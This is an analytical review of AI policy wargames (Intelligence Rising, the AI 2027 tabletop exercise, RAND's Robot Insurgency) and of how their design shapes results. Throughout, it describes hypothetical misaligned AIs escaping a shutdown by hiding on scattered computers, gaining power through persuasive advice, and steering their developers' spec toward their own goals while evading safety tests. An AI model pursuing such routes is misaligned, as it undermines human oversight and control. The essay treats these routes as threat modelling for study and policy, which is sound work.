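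Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth, so the players shared many of the facilitators' assumptions. They tended to be young, well educated, affluent, and from Europe or North America. Of the 35 games played in person or at a known location, 21 were in the UK and none were in China. The finding that China behaved responsibly therefore mostly reflects how Westerners imagine a responsible China. The authors note that players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that a confident portrayal isn't necessarily accurate. They would like other teams to develop similar games in other parts of the world and compare the results.

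Evaluating the players could show whether the game at least works as training. CSER describes surveying players before and after the game and observing them during it. Technology Strategy Roleplay had been collecting evaluations since 2019 but had not formally published them by mid-2024, and in February 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues still listed a study using surveys and interviews as forthcoming. Until such results appear, the evidence that the game changes players' minds comes from the people who run it, whose impression is that players became more open to the idea of dramatic change and more humble about strategy.

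The game has kept changing. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" of options for governing AI, and the study leaves out games that used it. By 2025 teams could play OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios, which partly addresses a weakness noted in the study, that the older version neglected start-ups. The charity also planned three "high-stakes" games for people from government, industry and civil society, linked to a documentary film. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the facilitator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, so the facilitator's opinions evidently still matter a great deal.

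### Where the pace comes from

The designers made AI progress in the game "faster than our median estimates". They wanted players to feel that AI might advance sooner than they expected. They also needed transformative AI to arrive while world politics was still recognisable, because few people could convincingly play a president in 2100. Avin and colleagues say they point out this bias in every debriefing.

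The length of a session also limits the timelines a game can show. A session has four to six turns, each representing two years, so it covers 8 to 12 years and cannot show transformative AI taking 30 years to arrive. If each turn represented one year, the same moves and dice rolls would produce transformative AI in half the time.

The bonuses on the cards also affect the pace. Suppose, for simplicity, that a company puts all its talent into research and gains one unit of talent for every die that succeeds. Since a third of the dice succeed on average, its talent grows by about a third each turn and doubles in a little under five years. With a bonus of two units per success, it would double in less than three years. Neither figure is evidence of how fast real companies grow.

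Players can change the pace within these limits by agreeing to pause, sabotaging a rival, or cutting off the supply of chips. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that such disruptions slowed AI progress but didn't stop it. This is a reasonable guess about the real world, but it depends partly on the facilitator, who decides how much research a team loses when the chips run out.

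The authors say that the game's accelerated timeline turned out to be surprisingly close to actual progress between 2020 and 2024, closer than the slower pace they had thought more likely. This counts in favour of their technology tree, although they don't score it against when each technology arrived. It doesn't show that playing the game helps to predict progress, because the designers chose the pace and built it into the tree before the 43 games began.

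### What happens to the AI

In Intelligence Rising, teams develop AI as a technology. Nobody plays as the AI, and it has no money or moves of its own. When a team deploys transformative AI, the facilitator considers how much safety research the team has done and rolls dice to decide whether the system is safe. Facilitators have differed in how they make this decision. If the roll fails, everybody loses, and the facilitator tells the players how the story ends.

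The game therefore leaves out everything needed to estimate how fast an AI could gain resources. A misaligned system might take a week or ten years to earn its first billion dollars, or might get caught trying, and these would all count as the same failed roll. The companies' scores can't be used for the estimate either, because Alphabet gains budget and talent by already having customers, offices and a legal right to operate. An AI acting against its developers would have to do without these or find someone to provide them.

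The game can provide possible starting conditions for other exercises. If real companies and governments behaved like the players, a misaligned AI would probably be deployed without a delay for safety, and thieves might already have copied it to a second country. The governments best placed to stop it would be busy watching each other. A designer could start a different game at that point, with someone playing the AI, as in the AI Futures Project's exercise.

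## The AI Futures Project exercise: a player takes the part of the AI

The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, runs a wargame in which one participant plays the AI and the others play the people who build it, use it or try to stop it. The AI's player pursues the AI's goals over several turns, and the other players have to work out what those goals are. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a dice roll decides whether an advanced AI turns out to be safe.

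Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which companies use AI to speed up AI research until superhuman AI arrives at the end of 2027. The wargame starts partway through this story.

### The starting position

A game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Past players include congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organisers call it a tabletop exercise, but it is also a wargame, like Intelligence Rising.

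Play begins in April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human programmers. China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and can run its own copy. Both countries are using the AI to speed up their AI research.

In the published story, the American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. By mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. The main Chinese project, led by a company called DeepCent, uses almost half of that, or about 6 percent of the world total. When the project steals OpenBrain's weights, it has the same model but can't run nearly as many copies.

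The organisers start the game in April 2027 because it is the last point in the story that they consider anything like a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then, and that no AI company will have good enough security to keep China out. After that, governments may consider extreme moves, which are much harder to predict from trends, so role-play seems a sensible way to explore them. But nobody can use this game to test whether better security would have slowed the AI down, because China already has its copy before the first turn.

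The AI also starts out running in the data centres of a leading AI company, whose staff want to give it more work, so it doesn't need to hire someone to rent chips for it. It can gain power without earning any money, by taking control of what people have already given it access to. How fast it can do that depends mainly on how closely they supervise it and how much they trust it, and much less on banks and landlords.

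### Half an hour for a few months

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describes playing the AI. A dozen people sat around a conference table, with the players acting as the US President and the President's chief of staff directly opposite him. The man on his left played the whole "AI safety ecosystem", and a facilitator from the AI 2027 team ran the session. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and Adler's character became more capable over the rounds, including at training more powerful AI systems.

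Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful ones might or might not share human values. Adler's roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Players in other sessions have also drawn the AI's goals from a range that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two.

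The draw keeps the AI's player from choosing to be a villain just for fun, and it stops the other players from assuming that the AI is hostile. Because the organisers set the odds of the draw, the share of games with a misaligned AI is not evidence about real systems.

The AI's abilities grow at the pace forecast in AI 2027, so speed is largely an assumption of the exercise. The game usually starts about nine months before superintelligence. If each round represents three months, the human players have three rounds, or an hour and a half, before it arrives. A treaty that takes six months to negotiate would use two of those rounds. If the designers had assumed that the same progress would take three years, there would be twelve rounds, and ten would remain after the treaty was negotiated.

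Players can still interrupt this pace by agreeing to a pause or blowing up data centres, but they can't discover that AI research would have been slower than the designers expected.

The facilitator has a lot of influence over the rest of the game. One player of the AI Futures game commented on this under *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's post about building a larger AI game. The commenter wanted to trust the game to respond accurately to players' creative strategies, but felt that the facilitator only had time for quick, improvised rulings. If rulings take up half of a 30-minute round, each of a dozen players gets a little over a minute, which is very little time to decide whether a secret plan to copy an AI onto foreign servers would get past the people guarding them. The same commenter remembered the session lasting more than six hours, so some games evidently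 run well past the advertised four.

Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran the exercise once unchanged and then wrote its own version, which gives players some of the facilitator's role in judging moves. Its *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour, four-round session in Warsaw in September 2025 with 19 leaders of the animal movement. Every player received a set of probability cards, presumably for showing how likely they thought a move was to succeed. Averaging the players' guesses would make a ruling depend less on one facilitator, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken belief that all the players shared.

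The Warsaw game also shows how a scripted advance in AI can remove an obstacle that players have created. Vegan employees at a big AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked at first, giving the players real influence over the company. After the second round, the facilitators announced that American companies had built AGI. The strikers were now replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them.

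### From games to scenario and back again

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 by starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They started over from scratch many times before they had a version they found plausible. They first wrote the ending in which the race continues, then added a more hopeful branch.

Players in the games made moves that the AI Futures Project might not have thought of on its own. The project says that experience from the games informed the scenario, but it doesn't say which events in the story came from the games.

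Sources differ on the number of games. The project's website says that "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of people informed the scenario, but it also mentions "over 30" runs of the exercise. A teaching guide to the scenario, also called *AI 2027*, reports a figure of roughly 25 from the scenario's writers. These numbers are probably compatible. Twenty-five games of 8 to 14 people would have 200 to 350 places, which fits "hundreds of people" better than a dozen games would. The figure of 30 most likely includes games played after the scenario came out in April 2025.

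Games therefore helped shape the scenario, which now sets the games' starting position and pace. If a later game ends much as AI 2027 does, that only weakly supports the scenario, because the players started from its premises and many have probably read it. Adler is among the people the project thanks for reviewing drafts.

Most games end with superintelligence, as expected when the pace is fixed in advance, but other results vary. Sometimes governments do very little and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. In the animal-welfare versions, every run moved towards war between the United States and China. Since the original game seldom ends in world war, the format alone doesn't seem to force that ending.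 The new scenario, or players who knew more about farming than about deterrence, may have pushed the games that way. Sentient Futures would change the rules next time so that players spend more of their moves on animals and fewer on the AI race.

### A forecast that has moved

When the group began writing, the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought superhuman AI was as likely as not to arrive. His co-author Eli Lifland explained this on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). By publication, the team still thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superhuman AI, but their median was now later, so they put most of the probability on the years after 2027.

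The project now tracks a milestone called the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder in the game. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that early in 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

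Later in the year, the project compared AI 2027 with actual events and estimated that real progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 percent. The game's April 2027 start therefore looks only a little early.

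The politics has matched the scenario less well. In AI 2027, China begins merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026. The project's forecasters think this probably hasn't happened, because they would have heard about it. They still consider 12 percent a reasonable guess for China's share of compute. The scenario also has one American company pull clearly ahead, but by early 2026 several were competing closely for the lead. A game with a single dominant company therefore leaves out rivals that might steal the AI, compete with it or report what it was doing.

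The speed of the AI's gains depends less on the date of the first superhuman coder than on what happens next. The same update changed the project's forecasting model to include the time needed to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the three forecasters also adjusted the model's estimates of the time from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task. He set a minimum of six months for this step in a quarter of his simulations. Each simulation also has a maximum, drawn from two, five or ten years, or no limit.

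The people behind the game are thus unsure whether this step would take months or years, but the standard game uses one fast pace. They already roll dice for the AI's goals, and could also roll for its rate of progress to see how often the human players do better with more time. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario about what its authors think governments should do, offers another pace to try. In that scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China hadn't acted to delay it for ten years.

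### Playing something smarter than yourself

Within a few rounds, Adler was playing a character who was supposed to be far more intelligent than he was, a problem the President's player didn't have. He thought his plans were "probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could dream up."

Uncorrected, this would make the AI in the game too slow and too easy to catch, but a facilitator who knows about the problem can compensate. Suppose the AI's player wants to take over a company's security team but can't think of a convincing plan. The facilitator may let the takeover succeed anyway, reasoning that a superintelligence would have found a way. That may be right, but the AI's speed in the game then depends on the facilitator's opinion of superintelligence, and nobody can tell from the result whether the facilitator gave the AI too much help or too little.

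The human side has a similar handicap. A real president has intelligence agencies and thousands of officials, and in Adler's game one man represented every AI safety organisation in the world. These simplifications may make the humans seem slower than they would really be. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

A human player's success could be treated as a minimum for what an AI could do, as in the proposal for a team of experts to play a rogue AI in a workshop. That reasoning is weaker here, because the workshop team would have to make its equipment work, while Adler only had to convince the facilitator that his plan would work. If a real bank or security team would have stopped the plan, its success in the game doesn't establish a minimum.

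The players can also concentrate on the early rounds. In April 2027 the AI is superhuman at coding but may be much less capable at politics, so a clever human can play it fairly well. The player's portrayal becomes less believable with each later round. An organiser who wanted evidence about an AI's first moves could stop after the second round, before the player has to invent what a superintelligence would do.

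Another commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggested letting an online audience play the AI together. A hundred people working for 30 minutes would put in 50 hours of thought, compared with half an hour from a single player. They could look up facts, check each other's plans and talk to several human players at once. The Endgame, another game about AI, has tried this on a small scale, with three players sharing the AI role. More people would probably help with speed and breadth of knowledge, two advantages a real AI would have. It is less clear that they would help with insight, since a hundred ordinary chess players discussing each move can still lose to one grandmaster.

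Designers could instead give the AI's player better information. The post's author suggests keeping the AI's current abilities secret from everyone else. Designers could go further by showing the AI's player the other teams' private plans, or by letting the player take back one failed move per round. These advantages would imitate the results of greater intelligence without requiring a more intelligent player, although the designers would again have to guess how large to make them.

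### A pause led by Washington and a pause led by Beijing

Newer variants of the game change how competent and worried the governments are. In "Plan A", which is similar to the policy in AI 2040, the US administration is more competent and more alarmed about AI than the organisers expect in reality, and it leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The humans won that game easily. The AIs easily won "Optimal China", in which the Chinese government is the competent and alarmed one and regards both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable.

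One person who played in both games later wrote about them without disclosing their role or who else was there. Their explanation was that China has much less power to push a treaty through. If talks fail, the United States can go back to a race it is probably winning, with some risk that an AI takes over. China would be losing that race, so it accepts almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the Plan A game, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

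In Optimal China, the Chinese government could be ahead on safety and put everything into catching up on compute, and still have nothing to offer an American government that wasn't interested. Kokotajlo thought China's player could have been bolder, and later said he would like to try again with a China that pressed for a deal early. The participant noted that China had little time, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence.

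The designers decided which government would be worried about AI, how much compute each country had, and how many months were left. These choices account for much of the result. The players decided that Brazil would back down and that China would be cautious. Other players might well have chosen differently, particularly if somebody from Brazil's foreign ministry had played.

Two games are far too few to show whether the outcome depended on which government was worried. The players may also have differed, and the AI's goals were drawn at random each time. If humans won half of all games regardless of which government was worried, a human win in the first game and a loss in the second would still happen one time in four. The argument about bargaining power is more convincing than the two results, and one could have made it without playing. The games probably added the experience of trying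 to get a treaty as China and failing.

### Power through persuasion

In these games, an AI can effectively take over the world by giving advice. The participant in both variants observed that this can happen early, when the AI is very good at persuasion but not yet superhuman. Once AI advice is good enough, every important person needs an AI adviser to keep up with rivals who have one. The AI then learns what everybody is planning and can exploit any conflict between them.

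Persuasion can also make a seemingly safe AI dangerous. AI companies write documents setting out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. An AI with its own goals might still follow its spec and let people correct it. If the people who maintain the spec ask for its advice on the next version, it could recommend a few reasonable-sounding changes. If they adopt these, the company would train the next model on a spec slightly closer to what the AI wanted. After several rounds, the AI may have the goals and permissions it wanted without ever disobeying anyone.

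The AI in Optimal China was roughly of this kind, wanting power but keeping to some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for flagrantly bad behaviour, which this AI would have avoided. The participant knew of no good real-world tests for power-seeking or persuasion, and thought it was difficult to build realistic situations for them.

A draw set the AI's goals in that game, and the player chose to make it well-mannered. The safety tests failed because someone judged that they wouldn't catch the AI. That judgement seems fair for tests that check only for obvious misconduct, but a facilitator with more faith in the companies could have ruled that the AI was discovered in the first round.

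The participant doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as they are in these games. The doubt is reasonable, because the games don't show how a real president would respond to a real AI. When the AI's player advises the President's player, the President's player may decide whether to be convinced, in which case the AI is only as persuasive as the person playing it. The facilitator may instead rule that the President is convinced, which makes the AI as persuasive as the facilitator believes it would be.

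The setting also makes advice an unusually effective way to influence other players. A player with half an hour to run a superpower will welcome help from someone who seems to understand the situation. The person playing the President lacks the checks a real president may have, such as a spouse who questions the advice, a party to satisfy and twenty years of experience with flattering advisers, and faces no real consequences if the advice turns out badly.

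Real AI systems beat champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Those experiments didn't measure whether officials handed over control of anything important, and a president would probably hear from several AI systems and many people who disagreed. An AI could plausibly gain influence through advice, but the games provide little evidence that it could do so within a few months. An exercise could test this by having each official write down a decision before hearing from the AI.

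Despite these doubts, the participant concluded that it may be worth making AI systems more willing to accept correction and preventing them from gaining undue influence over their users, since an AI could follow its spec and still be highly persuasive.

### How many AIs are there?

A reader of the participant's account thought the game drastically simplified the AIs by grouping them into one to four factions. Companies give each copy of a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about what job it is doing and for whom. The reader expected many of a future AI's goals to come from these instructions, with its training mostly setting limits on them. There would then be thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with different goals.

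The organisers replied that compute is very unevenly distributed. In Optimal China, the AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same instructions, with a few variants designed to work smoothly together. They made up about 20 percent of all AIs at the start and a little over 50 percent at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90 percent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. The organisers therefore thought it reasonable to model one to four main factions, plus many minor AIs that could cause trouble and give warnings but had no significant power.

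The participant added that the game was meant to represent some of this variety. In one phase, the public had access to the most advanced AIs. In another, the leading company kept its best model to itself, and one AI with nearly half of the world's compute was far ahead of the others. The public's AIs didn't change the outcome, though the participant thought they could have if there had been a pause. The AI's player also had AIs with different system prompts come into conflict quite often. When a power struggle broke out inside an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the instructions.

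The organisers' figures only partly resolve the objection. If a million minor AIs share the remaining 10 percent of compute, each has about one ten-millionth of the world total, and none could do much alone. Together, though, they have nearly as much compute as China does in AI 2027. They could matter a great deal if many of them independently told their users that something was wrong, since a warning takes little compute. A large faction also might not act as one. A million copies with the same instructions could cooperate closely, or some could report the others for breaking the rules. An AI that has to hide its plans from its own copies would gain power more slowly than one that can rely on them.

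The reader asked for a more decentralised version of the game, and the organisers encouraged people to make their own variants. It would be useful to play the same scenario with two factions and then with twenty, and compare how long the leading AI takes to gain half of the world's compute.

Such comparisons would have to report amounts as well as shares. In the same game, missile strikes with conventional warheads destroyed data centres holding much of the world's compute. Suppose the leading AI has 20 of the world's 100 units of compute, and strikes destroy 60 units belonging to others. Its share rises from 20 to 50 percent without it gaining any chips. New chips also become more important. If Taiwan makes 2 units a month, its monthly output rises from 2 to 5 percent of the world total. The participant noticed during play that Taiwan suddenly mattered even more than before.

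### A shutdown that came too late

In another game based on AI 2027, held in Washington, the players included former government officials and well-known AI thinkers. The AI openly went rogue, and governments around the world shut AI down, even unplugging the servers. The humans still lost, according to *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player's essay in the newsletter The Real AI. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a handful of computers in different places.

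When the game ended, the players discussed the position and largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everybody else. It might expand by hacking, by manipulating people, or by some method that none of them would think of.

This ending depended partly on the scenario, which assumed an AI clever enough to survive in hiding and progress so fast that a few months could decide the outcome. It also depended on someone's judgment of how long an international shutdown would take and whether a copy could escape in the meantime. The players chose to shut down every AI, including those that might have helped them hunt for the rogue copy. The essay's author wrote that the players had behaved as though they had all the time in the world to rebuild safer systems.

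That last choice is the most instructive part. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has discussed the assumption that friendly AIs can fight for control as effectively as a rogue AI can. If that is correct, the side with more resources should usually win, and unplugging the friendly AIs gives up the humans' main advantage. The essay's author is wary of relying on this. Friendly AIs might need so much freedom to act at superhuman speed that people would be handing power to them instead. People might also feel they had to keep building stronger AIs forever, in case a rogue one was hiding. In April 2027 of the scenario, nobody knows which AIs are friendly.

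The game stopped just before the stage that matters most for estimating speed, when the AI would try to gain more compute. The AI had escaped, but it had only a few computers, and most of the world's data centres were offline. Suppose it needed ten thousand times as much compute to threaten governments, which is a little over 13 doublings. If its compute doubled every month, that would take just over a year. If each doubling took a year because people were watching chip sales and inspecting buildings, it would take more than 13 years. The players would count both as a loss, but in the second case governments would have over a decade to find the AI.

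## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise: officials respond to AI agents already out of control

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, AI agents have escaped human control and are spreading around the world, and participants advise the US President on how to respond. As in Intelligence Rising, nobody plays the AI. Robot Insurgency starts at a later stage, though, when an unsafe system has already got into cars, drones and water supplies, whereas Intelligence Rising ends once a team deploys such a system. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

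### Two hours as the President's advisers

RAND calls the format "The Day After". Its researchers first used it to study the spread of nuclear weapons, and in the 1990s they adapted it for attacks on computer networks, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. Senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through a fictional crisis, then proposed ways to make such a crisis less likely or less harmful. A summary of that work, RAND's *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, notes that participants didn't want to overreact to a problem that was still largely hypothetical.

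In the AI version, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. For Robot Insurgency, they act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each participant represents the interests of one post on the committee but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

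The exercise has two turns. In each, an expert briefs the committee and answers questions, and the participants discuss what the situation means for national security. They then consider courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up and recommend what the President should do. After the second turn, the facilitator asks them to look back at their first recommendations. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis.

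A dedicated notetaker records the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from different groups and list the key judgements, missing capabilities and missing plans. Smith and colleagues explain that the notetakers also record needs that a discussion only implied, so some entries on these lists are RAND's interpretation rather than something a participant asked for.

RAND calls these tabletop exercises games too, but they have no opposing side, and no umpire rules on whether a recommendation works.

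### The attack and the following week

The scenario is set in late 2025 or early 2026, less than a year after the sessions. A cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks in other countries, but nobody knows who is responsible. The committee has to decide how to respond and how to prevent more attacks.

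The second turn begins a week later. The government has confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer-controlled machinery worldwide and begun to act on their own, for instance by taking over factories. They haven't communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

Smith and colleagues wanted a scenario that would be useful for both large cyberattacks that use AI and the loss of control over an AI system. They reasoned that a rogue AI would have to act through computer networks, at least at first, so a government would need many of the same defences against both. They emphasised loss of control because it could do so much harm, but acknowledged that it is unclear how it would happen.

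The dates in the scenario have passed without such an attack. The most notable incident so far was in July 2026, when OpenAI's models reportedly went rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) recounts this incident while arguing that fears of an imminent AI apocalypse are unfounded.

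### Who took part

Fifty people took part, about two thirds of them analysts from RAND and other research organisations. "Principals" in this table are the most senior officials, such as former deputy secretaries of government departments.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
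| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The groups' membership varied widely. The fourth consisted entirely of current and former officials, 11 of the 17 in the whole exercise. The third had nine junior analysts, one government staff member and no principals. Smith and colleagues usually report whether a point came up in one, two or all of the groups, but they don't separate officials' views from analysts'. It would be useful to know whether the fourth group reached different conclusions, since its members most resembled the people who would sit on a real committee.

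RAND's team began with officials whose current or most recent office dealt closely with AI policy. They added officials from agencies with national security duties that AGI might affect, people whom earlier invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI even if their jobs didn't involve it. RAND's own AI policy experts also suggested names. The team sent invitations to the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and to the intelligence agencies. Most of the serving officials who came were civil servants, though several were from the military.

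The list of participants is impressive for a research exercise, but they would probably recognise a rogue AI sooner than a real committee would. Many were already interested in AI, and all had come to an event in a series called "Day After AGI". They also had reason to suspect AI was involved from the first turn. Officials in a real crisis would have no such hint, and might spend days on other explanations before anyone suggested that an AI was acting by itself.

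### Choosing whom to blame

The participants' advice depended mainly on who they thought had carried out the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted the United States to act first in places where China might move next, such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they might want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

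These responses are largely incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation. Some participants in every group therefore wanted the government to invest in analysing AI cyberattacks quickly and tracing them to their source.

The groups were bound to care about the culprit, because the first turn describes a deadly attack and leaves out who did it. The conflict between the responses is more informative, because it means that a wrong guess could do more damage than a slow one by making the right response harder to carry out later. The participants also identified steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and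 vehicles.

Every group wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. The participants didn't know which systems were vulnerable. For infrastructure, they had only the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, such as water and energy, which doesn't show which systems to disconnect first. The companies that make and run the machines would have to help, and some of those companies are abroad. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since an AI that had taken over a robot's software could presumably disable a software switch. Two groups also discussed the risks to security and civil rights of putting shutdown switches in so many products.

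In the second turn, all the groups wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China set up before the crisis. At least some participants in each group wanted plans for developing AI cyberdefences during an attack. By contrast, the players in the Washington game based on AI 2027 shut down every AI, including any that might have helped them.

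Two groups discussed how the public would react. Some participants thought the government might have to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed. All four groups' plans relied on contacting companies and foreign governments, but only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the phone and internet networks, a serious problem for all four plans.

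Many participants thought that existing capabilities wouldn't be enough, and that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far. The first judgement is more useful, because officials know what their agencies can do today, while the second mostly reflects a scenario in which the AI is already everywhere. Another RAND study, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), considers how governments should deal with AI's growing abilities in cyberattacks and also recommends more AI expertise in government and stronger infrastructure.

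### What the script decides

The script fixes the AI's spread in advance, so the exercise tests how officials respond, not how fast an AI could expand. RAND's team made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion.

The setting also favours the AI. Participants assume that technology and its weaknesses are about the same as today, apart from the changes in the briefing. The briefing introduces agents that can take over factories around the world, but no comparable improvement in defence. Real progress in AI would probably help both sides, though perhaps not equally or at the same time.

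Nobody plays the AI, so it can't react. Someone playing the AI might plant evidence pointing to China, so that participants would want to confront the country whose help they needed most. The player might also offer to restore the water supply in return for being left alone. Several participants wanted to understand the AI's motives and psychology so that they could communicate with it, but the exercise had nobody to respond as the AI.

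The first turn's mistakes also have no consequences in the second. A group that recommended sending ships towards Taiwan starts the second turn in the same position as one that recommended calling Beijing. If the second briefing had described a naval standoff, the group that recommended sending ships would have had to ask China for help during it. That would have tested how much harm a wrong accusation does, which the participants could only discuss.

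### How long an AI could expand unopposed

Forecasting an AI's gains requires estimating how long it could keep growing before anyone effectively opposed it. People have to notice the danger, work out that an AI is causing it, agree on what to do and do it. Robot Insurgency provides no figure for any of these delays. The attack makes the danger obvious from the start, the script allows a week to identify the cause, each committee has about an hour per turn to agree, and nobody carries out the plan.

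The exercise does provide some evidence about what would make the delays longer. Officials might blame the wrong country, or not know which machines to disconnect, or have no arrangement with the companies that run them. How much this matters depends on how fast the AI is growing. Suppose it controls 1,000 machines at the time of the attack, and that the number doubles every T days. After a delay of D days:

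machines controlled = 1,000 × 2^(D ÷ T)

If the number of machines the AI controls doubles every two days, it reaches about 11,000 after one week and about 16 million after four. If it doubles every 30 days, the figures are about 1,200 and 1,900. If officials spend those three extra weeks arguing about China, the AI therefore ends up with more than 1,400 times as many machines in the first case, but only about 1.6 times as many in the second. Real growth would slow as the AI ran out of easy targets, so 16 million isn't a realistic forecast. Still, someone who expects fast growth should care much more about how officials respond in the first few days than someone who expects slow growth.

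The benefit of an incomplete shutdown also depends on how fast the AI grows. Suppose the government disconnects 90 percent of the machines and the AI keeps growing at the same rate. An AI that doubles every two days regains its losses in about a week, while one that doubles every 30 days needs more than three months. Officials who can't find the remaining machines gain almost nothing against the faster AI, but they have time to keep looking if it is the slower one.

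The exercise leaves out the time before anyone notices the AI, which may be the longest delay. Its AI reveals itself by killing 26 people, but a more careful AI would avoid doing anything so conspicuous until it was hard to stop. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. It finds no clear agreement on which warning signs to look for and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Detection currently depends on AI companies' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently when tested.

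A later set of exercises gives more direct evidence of delay. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes Day After exercises with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so the government could no longer stop the attacks by pressuring one company.

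Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. Both are plausible reasons for a real government to hesitate. Shamir and colleagues report that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis, but a two-turn exercise leaves no time for real negotiations. The finding is still useful because it probably draws on what officials know from their own work.

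The delay may also depend on how fast people think the AI is moving. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company said it had already built it. Their advice depended on how much time they believed the government had. Those who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action that bypassed the usual government procedures. A forecaster therefore can't add a fixed three-week delay to every scenario. Officials who recognise a fast-moving AI may skip steps they would insist on with a slow one, though they may also make more mistakes.

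### Short games with many groups

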